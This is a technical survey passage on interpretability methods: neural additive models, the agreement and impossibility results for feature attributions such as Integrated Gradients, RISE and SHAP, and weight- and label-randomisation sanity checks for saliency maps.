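Some newer designs aim for simpler plots while keeping most of the accuracy. Koike restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or valley, and 15 of these terms gave an error of 66.0 on bike rentals. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* allows several curves per feature and uses simple rules to choose between them. For example, the hour 8 am adds 246 to the predicted rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. This design was never clearly less accurate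 than the explainable boosting machine without pairs, but the version with pairs was more accurate on 11 of the 24 datasets.

Xiong and colleagues also use several curves per feature, but a learned gate blends them based on the values of all the features. The model's error on house prices was 0.451, close to XGBoost's 0.443. A reader can see the highest and lowest contribution a feature could make at each value, but the exact contribution depends on the gate. The user can move the model back towards a plain additive one by penalising differences between the curves.

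### Shared basis functions and uncertainty bands

A separate network for every feature becomes expensive when there are many features. Radenovic and colleagues' neural basis model uses one network to compute about 100 basis functions, hₖ, and builds every curve from them:

fᵢ(x) = Σₖ aᵢₖ hₖ(x)

Each feature then needs only its own coefficients aᵢₖ, roughly 100 numbers instead of about 6,400 weights. For news articles with 146,016 word features, this reduces the model from 984 million parameters to 18 million. The shared version was slightly more accurate than the original on every dataset where the two could be compared. Each feature still has one curve, so sharing doesn't make the plots harder to read, but 146,016 curves are too many for a person to inspect. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds feature selection to both kinds of model for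 data with many features.

*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) adds an uncertainty band to each curve. After training, the method estimates how much each network's weights could vary while still fitting the data reasonably well, and converts this into a range of plausible curves. The variances of the curves add up to the variance of the total, so a reader can see which feature makes a particular prediction uncertain. The method also learns a separate penalty for each feature network, which can flatten the curve of an uninformative feature to almost zero.

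On a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, this version beat the original on 13 of 14 datasets and tied on the other. It can also suggest useful pairs of features. On a yacht dataset with 308 rows, adding ten pairs improved the score from 1.81 to 0.76. Lower is better, and LightGBM scored 1.37. The bands are probably too narrow when features are correlated, because the calculation treats the networks as independent and so ignores uncertainty about how to divide an effect between those features.

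### Why raw pixels don't work

Suppose a neural additive model has to detect an edge in an image of two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). An edge exists when the pixels differ. The scores for the two images with an edge, (0, 1) and (1, 0), add up to f₁(0) + f₂(1) + f₁(1) + f₂(0), plus twice the constant. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total, so images with and without an edge have the same average score, whatever curves the model learns.

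Real photographs make this worse because an object can appear anywhere and in any lighting, so the brightness of one fixed pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture contains a cat. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The original design would need about 964 million weights and would produce a curve for each number, and each curve would mean little individually. Pairwise terms could detect an edge between two pixels, but recognising an ear requires combining many pixels at once.

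Radenovic and colleagues instead applied additive models to named features. They passed photographs of birds through ResNet-50 and trained simple classifiers to score each cell of its 14 by 14 grid for attributes such as "orange legs" or "striped wings". They used the highest score in the grid as the value of each attribute, so each photograph had 278 features. The additive model then learned one curve per attribute, and each species had its own weight for that curve.

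With 200 species, the neural additive model identified 76.3% of birds correctly and an unrestricted network 76.8%. With 1,486 species, the figures were 41.9% and 45.8%, but a neural basis model with pairwise terms reached 46.8%. All of these models used the same 278 attributes as input, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by reducing a photograph to named attributes. The curves describe exactly how the model uses the attribute scores, but not how ResNet-50 produced those scores from the photograph. If ResNet-50 gives "orange legs" a high score because of a branch, the plots will show how much that score contributed to the prediction but not that it was wrong.

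## What can be proved about attributions

An additive model's formula is simple enough that we can work out exactly what Integrated Gradients and RISE would return for it. The two methods agree, which makes additive models a good starting point for understanding why the methods disagree on other models.

### An additive model explained two ways

Write the model as F(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with a baseline x′. As the previous section explained, Integrated Gradients gives each feature the difference in height of its curve between the baseline and the input:

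IGᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

For RISE, suppose each feature is visible with probability p, independently of the others, and takes its baseline value when hidden. Feature i then contributes p fᵢ(xᵢ) + (1 − p) fᵢ(x′ᵢ) on average. Let C be the average score over all masks. If we keep only the masks that show feature i, its average contribution becomes fᵢ(xᵢ) and nothing else changes. The RISE value is therefore

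S(i) = C + (1 − p)(fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ))

C is the same for every feature, so RISE returns the Integrated Gradients attributions multiplied by 1 − p, plus a constant.

The loan applicant from the previous section had contributions of −0.9, +0.4 and −0.3 to the log-odds, and the model's constant was +1.4. Suppose the baseline is a reference applicant with contributions of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The loan applicant's score is 0.6, the reference applicant's is 1.6, and the average score over all masks with p = 1/2 is 1.1.

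| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit in use | −0.9 | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| Average age of accounts | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 1.35 |
| Instalment loans still owed | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.90 |

Both methods rank the features in the same order. Each RISE value includes the 1.1, so all of them are positive, even those for the two features that lower the score.

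Occlusion, Shapley averaging and the Banzhaf value also give the same attributions for an additive model. Covert and colleagues point out that each is a weighted average of the changes in score when a feature switches from its baseline value to its input value, and in an additive model those changes are the same whatever values the other features take.

Grad-CAM also has an additive case, when the network ends in pooling and a linear layer. For such a network, if we apply Integrated Gradients to the cells of the last feature maps, with a baseline of zero, and sum the attributions over the maps, we get Grad-CAM's grid before the ReLU.

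These results depend on which score the user explains. The loan model is additive only in log-odds, so the methods can still give different attributions for the probability.

### Interactions and correlated features

The earlier example min(x₁, x₂) is not a sum of single-feature functions. With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to x₁. RISE with p = 1/2 gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1/2 each, and gives an irrelevant third feature 1/4.

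*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for methods that hide features. If two such methods hide features in the same way and measure the same behaviour of the model, the difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interaction terms. One example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and each method hides features by averaging over their possible values. Revealing x₁ while everything else is hidden changes the output by 0, because the positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out. Hiding x₁ while everything else is visible changes it by 6. Shapley averaging gives 3. If we consider only inputs with x₂ = 1, the interaction disappears and all three methods give 6.

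Herbinger and colleagues identify a second source of disagreement. In their example, x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high. A method that hides x₃ by averaging over all its values gives x₄ an attribution of 2x₄. A method that averages only over the values of x₃ that are likely given x₄ gives it 2x₄ plus the expected value of x₃. The two methods disagree even though x₃ and x₄ don't interact. The RISE derivation above avoids this problem because each hidden feature has one fixed value.

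Integrated Gradients falls outside that theorem because it changes all the features gradually instead of hiding some of them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a result that does cover it, along with any other method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives zero to features the model ignores. If a model uses only one feature, completeness requires that feature to get the whole difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. For a smooth model with many features, the attributions equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a correction. If the method also responds gradually to changes in the model, how sharply the model curves limits the size of the correction. Methods of this kind therefore give similar attributions for a model that is nearly linear.

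Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all miss the same things. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that how closely methods agreed with each other did not track how closely they matched the measured effects of altering a language model's internal features.

### Two models with the same attribution

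Consider two models with a single feature t:

f(t) = t and g(t) = 4t − 3t²

Both f and g output 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness therefore requires an attribution of 1 for both. But g peaks at t = 2/3 and is falling at t = 1. If t rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g drops to 0.77, so a positive attribution does not show that a higher t would raise the score.

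Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem. It has three premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. This ties the attribution to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must include models that behave in any given way near the input and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. If the model must be wt for some number w, an attribution of 1 at t = 1 shows that w is 1, and so reveals the slope.
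- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The baseline may be one reference input or a whole distribution of them. If it were a single point at t = 0.9, just below the input, the attribution for g would be 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, which has the right sign.

Together, the premises make it possible to construct pairs like f and g by starting with two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, then changing one of them far from the input until their attributions match. Because the attributions are the same, no way of interpreting them can distinguish the two models.

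The theorem's conclusion is about yes/no questions about the model, such as whether a slightly higher t would raise the score. A test's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the true answer is no, each taken in the worst case over all models in the class. (This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom of the same name.) According to the theorem, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity.

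A user can do equally well without looking at the model. Someone who says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Attributions can't improve on such guessing in the worst case. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 says yes with probability q. The user is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g, so the worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity can't add up to more than 1.

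The theorem limits how much a user can infer from an attribution method that has both completeness and linearity. A method can have both, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, and a 2026 paper on feature rankings wrongly describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

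### The gradient and the average case

The plain gradient, which is not complete and does not depend on a baseline, does better on this question. At t = 1 the gradient of g is −2, which correctly predicts that g will fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes.

How small the change must be depends on how quickly the model's gradient changes, which the user usually doesn't know. At t = 0.5 the gradient of g is 1, and a small increase in t raises the output. An increase of 1/3 takes t past the peak to a point where the output is again 1.25, and any larger increase makes the output lower than that.

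The bound of 1 minus sensitivity comes from the worst models in the class, and a trained network may be very different from them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result, in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof uses a baseline with a mean of zero, and the fraction would be different for other models and baselines. For example, suppose the models have the form at + bt², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. With a baseline of 0, the attribution at t = 1 is a + b and the slope is a + 2b, and these have opposite signs only about 10% of the time.

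### Experiments on trained networks

To test whether the problem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions for two tasks. The recourse task is to find which way to change a feature to get a better score, as a rejected loan applicant might want to do. The spurious-feature task is to find whether the model's output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant.

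On both tasks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP often performed close to random guessing. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failures described by the theorem also occur outside functions built for a proof. However, both tasks concern what happens when a feature changes from its current value, which neither method was designed to measure.

### How far the theorem reaches

For g, an attribution of 1 correctly measures how much of the difference in output between t = 0 and t = 1 is due to t. The theorem doesn't rule out this use of Integrated Gradients, but it does rule out the common inference from "this feature contributed +1" to "more of this feature would raise the score". A lender who used attributions to advise rejected applicants would be making that inference.

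The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or RISE because they aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among the methods that still lack this kind of theory. But in the example of f and g, RISE with on-off masks and a hidden value of 0 also gives t the same value for both models, because it runs them only at t = 0 and t = 1, where their outputs are the same. Softer masks would test some values in between, but none above 1.

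Grad-CAM uses gradients at the input being explained, so changing the model's behavior only on distant inputs doesn't affect the explanation. In a network whose last convolutional layer is followed by global average pooling and a linear layer, the weights show exactly how the score would respond to a change of any size in a cell of that convolutional layer. They don't show how it would respond to a change in the photograph, because the layers between the pixels and the cells can be as nonlinear as any other network.

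In a neural additive model, f and g could both be shape functions. A table of contributions would show a difference of 1 from the baseline for both, so the user would need the plotted curves to see that g falls at t = 1. A curve shows the contribution at every value of the feature, while the table shows it only at the input's value.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that RISE maps change slowly between similar inputs if the model's score does. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two images, whether natural or masked. Applying the same mask to both images can't move them further apart, so each pair of masked scores differs by at most L times the original distance. The RISE values are averages of these scores, so the same limit applies to them. A stable map can still be wrong, since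 a method that drew the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

### Replies, and asking the model directly

Sarpong and Commey argue that many failures of attribution methods come from assumptions that users never stated. When two methods disagree, they think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method's attributions depend on its own baseline, path or way of hiding features. They propose that papers report these choices along with the heatmap. This would help with disagreements between methods, but stating the baseline doesn't make an attribution of 1 any more informative about the slope of g.

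Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the axioms are the problem. Completeness and the rule about ignored features are so restrictive that every method satisfying them is a variation on gradient times input. They keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple models. With two features, the simplest model outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. They choose attributions for these rectangle models, approximate the full model by a sum of many small ones, and add up their attributions. One natural choice gives each feature the model's average output over all values of the other feature. For an input at t = 1, this still assigns 1 to both f and g, so dropping completeness is not enough to tell them apart.

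Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends explanation methods on more general grounds, against critics who say that the methods disagree with each other and are necessarily false. Sullivan argues that scientists routinely use idealisations, which distort reality on purpose, and that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects attributions merely because they simplify, but it is less help to a loan applicant, who would get bad advice from an attribution with the wrong sign.

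Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether raising t from 1 to 1.1 would increase g, one evaluates g(1.1) and gets 0.77. For a question about many possible changes, one can try a random sample. If at least 10% of the changes would lower the score, 44 random tries have a better than 99% chance of finding one that does. If only 0.1% would, the same chance requires about 4,600 tries. They show that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods once the task is clear.

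Direct queries require a specific question, and people often turn to a heatmap because they don't have a question yet. An attribution can still suggest which feature to test. Like RISE, direct queries use altered inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Rankings of correlated features

Direct queries reveal how one particular model behaves, but retraining can produce a different model that is just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this puts a limit on rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They consider three properties:

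- A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the training procedure can produce two models that differ in which of two features they rely on more. For example, one model may rely more on income and the other more on debt. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, say income above debt, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the model that relies more on debt.

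Such pairs of models are common when features are correlated, because a model can get the same information from either feature. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. Two separately trained models then disagree about the order half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They give the example of a lender whose models use income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining with a different random seed could change the main reason the lender gives for refusing a loan.

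They checked the core theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also estimated how unequal the importance of two correlated features can become, but these estimates depend on a simplified model of training. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts that one feature will be 5.26 times as important as the other. In simulations, the trees used one feature between 1.30 and 2.49 times as often as the other, depending on the depth of the trees.

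Caraker and colleagues get stable rankings by training many models and averaging their attributions. The number of models needed depends on how large the true gap between two features is relative to the variation between training runs. By their formula, 3 models are enough if the gap equals the standard deviation of that variation, but 271 are needed if the gap is a tenth as large. If the features are interchangeable, no number of models is enough to rank them, and they should be reported as tied.

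The theorem does not show that attributions misdescribe individual models. If one model relies on income and another on debt, a faithful explanation should differ between them. Querying the model resolves the ambiguity that Bilodeau and colleagues found, but it doesn't resolve this disagreement between models, because every query to the first model will correctly confirm that it relies on income. Averaging attributions over retrained models describes the data and the training procedure, but an applicant refused by one model is entitled to the reasons for that model's decision. The choice between averaging and explaining a single model also arises with neural additive models, because retraining can move credit between the curves of correlated features.

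## Tests that randomise the model or the labels

A faithful explanation of a model can change when the model is retrained, but it should change much more if the new model has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests, which they called sanity checks, on this idea. One is the random-weights test mentioned earlier. The other compares the original network's map with the map for a second network trained on shuffled labels. If a method returns nearly the same map for both networks in either test, the map can't be explaining what the original network learned.

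### Random weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time from the output down, until no trained weights remained. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

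They compared the maps by eye and with three kinds of measure:

- Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps. They computed it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values, which treat −3 as 3.
- Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches of the two maps by their brightness, contrast and pattern.
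- A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as more of the network became random, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for two copies of a network, one trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and one untrained. A doctor could not have used such a map to check what the trained network relied on.

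With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still marked the same pixels as important, but it was now arbitrary whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

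Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its structural similarity stayed near the top of the range, as did that of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so many patches of its maps are nearly flat and look alike even if the bright area has moved.

### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and they trained each network until it was more than 95% accurate on the training images, though it did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on the digits and clothing, so it provides no direct evidence about large photograph classifiers.

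The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign but the digit was still recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

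A digit that stays visible in the explanation is weaker evidence against a method when the labels are shuffled than when the weights are random. A network that has memorised shuffled labels has still learned from the images, and the digit's strokes are almost the only information it could have used.

### Why the outline survives

With a black baseline, the last step of Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by each pixel's brightness, so a white digit on a black background produces a digit-shaped map whatever the gradients are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

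The paper makes an algebra error for a linear model. For a score of w · x, it gives each feature's Integrated Gradients attribution as half the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. The half should not be there, because the gradient is w at every point on the path and so its average is also w. With weights of 2 and 1, an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, the score is 5 and the correct attributions are 2 and 3. The paper's formula gives 1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5 and so violate completeness. The error doesn't affect the argument, because random weights still produce a noisy copy of the input.

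Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its outlines need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Pixels in a uniform area get the same value because they have the same pattern of active ReLUs, while an edge stands out because it changes that pattern.

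For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The results are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so only the ReLU at the edge is active. The gradient is −1 for the third pixel, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest. The map shows where the edge is, even though the network is untrained.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient also acts as an edge detector in the one-filter network but passes the test in deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

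### Whether to count the signs

Before the main paper appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped to devise Integrated Gradients, replied that for their method this result came from two choices in the analysis.

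One choice was to include black pixels. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero attribution from any network. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two maps rank the other two in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the maps is still 0.98, because both assign zero to the eight black pixels.

The other choice was to take absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the experiment on 50 digits. With signs included, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps dropped to 0. With absolute values but without the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They got about the same value (0.424) by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

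They also drew positive and negative attributions separately. Parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the network became random, and the highlighted strokes broke up. The sum of the attributions approached zero along with the score, a change that rescaling the map to full brightness hides. They tested only Integrated Gradients, and only on digits, and said they were not trying to show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

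The main paper then reported correlations with and without the signs of the attributions, and by then the two sides largely agreed on the facts. The numbers from Integrated Gradients depend on the trained weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at heatmaps rather than the numbers, and that a carelessly drawn heatmap can lose information.

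Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. As they randomised the network, the maps made without the multiplication soon looked random, and their structural similarity was about half that of the maps made with it.

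They then tested BERT, a language model, on the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions changed after randomisation, and their typical similarity to the original was close to zero. A word's embedding has no visible outline that could reappear in the attributions, and adding up its hundreds of attributions lets positive and negative values cancel. Results for Integrated Gradients on images therefore don't necessarily apply to text.

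Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, but the version without it lacks completeness. In the linear example above, it returns the weights 2 and 1, which describe the slope but don't add up to the score of 5.

### The choice of task and model

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the standard tasks make some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit. If so, a faithful method would return similar maps for both networks.

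They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. The plain gradient also passed.

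These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. But Yona and Greenfeld present example maps, not similarity scores over many images, and their results don't overturn the method's failure on ordinary photographs. Anyone who uses it on a standard classifier still has reason to worry that an untrained network would give the same map. Yona and Greenfeld argue instead that if both methods can pass, the test may be too weak to choose between them.

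The network's design also affects the result. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three object detectors and 15 images. They scored the maps by criteria such as whether the texture changed, and a higher score meant more sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 with or without SmoothGrad, but guided backpropagation scored 1, partly because its maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation.

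Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two are the same on this network.

The paper is inconsistent about the other detectors. According to its results section, every method passed the test with random weights, but according to its conclusion, SSD's maps were insensitive to the weights and only EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests. All the methods passed the label test, which used sonar images of marine debris and a version of SSD.

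### What survives when the top layers are random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. When the weights were randomised, explanations from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation changed less than those from gradient methods, but they were better at finding regions whose removal lowered the model's score. These results come from three networks and are averaged across 1,000 photographs.

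They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two patches, which is how much their pixels rise and fall together. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also about zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so gradient methods score better than they should. The measure can't distinguish a map that changed because the network changed from one that was noisy to begin with.

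The rest of the conflict comes from randomising the network from the top down. This leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test, and they still affect the maps in several ways:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can. A faithful method should give the grass no credit before or after randomisation.
- Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer in such a network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should also have stayed similar.
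- Large activations tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive result is at most about 3%.

These arguments explain why a good method may change only moderately when part of the network is random. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation on Inception v3, where the map persisted even after every layer had been randomised. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of that effect.

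### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the test. The smooth version averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so a method gains less from producing noisy maps. It also randomises the network's layers in order, starting with the lowest.

As expected, the averaging made gradient methods' explanations before and after randomisation more alike, but had little effect on guided backpropagation. It reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

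The efficient version computes the entropy of each map instead of comparing the maps directly. Entropy here measures how evenly a map's attributions are spread when sorted into bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network. For example, if 90% of the attributions are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split equal, the entropy rises to 0.69, an increase of 113%. Hedström and colleagues expect randomisation to make a faithful map more disordered because it makes the network's output more disordered.

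In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original order. None of the ten methods was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues included random attributions as a control, which should rank last. These usually ranked lower than in the original test, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes ranked below them.

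The entropy score does not depend on where the attributions are. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the bird to the sky without changing its size or brightness, the score would be zero even though the map had changed. The score could therefore penalise Grad-CAM, whose maps may stay smooth even when they highlight the wrong place.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74. In each of 16 comparisons, at least one new version beat the original, but often only slightly. They also note that the explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method, including guided backpropagation, would pass a test that required only some sensitivity to the weights.

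### Newer methods and better comparisons

The check is now routine for new attribution methods, and recent papers differ in how far they take the criticism into account. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into two simpler parts and explains those. It randomised the last three layers of VGG16, and for one version of its method the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 1.00. The trained earlier layers would explain some similarity, but a correlation this high means that the map hardly depended on the last three.

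*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a soft mask preserving the model's output. The masks can look like an edge detector's output, so the paper repeats the search on 100 photographs after randomising the whole network. The correlation between the old and new masks was only 0.278, and the selected regions overlapped by about 4%. The masks therefore depend on more than the edges in the photograph.

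Because of Binder and colleagues' objections, *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces structural similarity with the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of edge directions. This doesn't solve the problem of noise, because rank correlation is also close to zero for unrelated noisy maps.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a weather model and to five copies with random weights, then compared the trained model's map with the random models' maps. As a control, it also compared each map with the input, which can show whether two maps are similar only because both copy the input. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well, and the results were consistent across a hurricane forecast and 100 other predictions.

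### What a pass or a fail means

If a method gives the same map after full randomisation, that map can't help anyone debug the network or find out what it learned. This conclusion applies only to the kind of network and task tested, since guided backpropagation's results vary across networks and tasks. Absolute values, shared black pixels or trained lower layers could explain the similarity, so it makes sense to check for them before rejecting the method.

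A pass shows only that the weights affect the map. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and drew the resulting dots would pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and Sarpong and Commey describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM passes the check, yet it can highlight regions that a network cannot use. People can also alter a map without changing the model's predictions.

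*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the check as a measure of fidelity. But passing it establishes little, so it is better to treat a good result as a reason to run further tests.

### Applying the test to RISE

RISE adds up masks, not pixels, so it cannot directly copy the image onto the map. The network's weights affect the map only through the scores for the masked images. If a random network gives almost the same score to every masked image, the map is nearly flat, apart from sampling noise. Rescaling then turns that noise into a heatmap with full contrast.

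It is therefore important to use new masks for the random network. Two maps made from the same masks share the unevenness that the published formula adds, and may look similar for that reason alone.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested several methods on a vision transformer and compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. After full randomisation, the similarity stayed close to 1 for RISE but fell to 0.628 for Integrated Gradients. However, the agreement between RISE's patch rankings and the overlap between its brightest patches both fell, so cosine similarity understated how much the RISE map had changed.

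Every RISE value includes the average score, which inflates the cosine similarity between maps. In the earlier example with three regions, RISE gave A, B and C importances of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. If randomisation changed these to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the two most important regions would change from A and B to B and C, but the cosine similarity between the two maps would still be 0.89. The ordinary correlation, which first subtracts each map's average, would be −0.5.

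Tests of a related method are more encouraging but small. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses random masks to explain why a model considers two items similar or different. For a bee and a fly, shuffling the model's weights from the top down or from the bottom up produced maps whose correlations with the original ranged from −0.18 to 0.30. When only the fourth layer was shuffled, the correlation was 0.92. The method depends on the model as a whole, but the fourth layer made little difference to this map.

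### Applying the tests to additive models

A neural additive model passes the random-weights test almost by definition, because its curves are the outputs of its feature networks and new weights produce new curves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a corresponding test for built-in explanations, which changes the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes too. A neural additive model also passes this test, because editing a curve changes the predictions.

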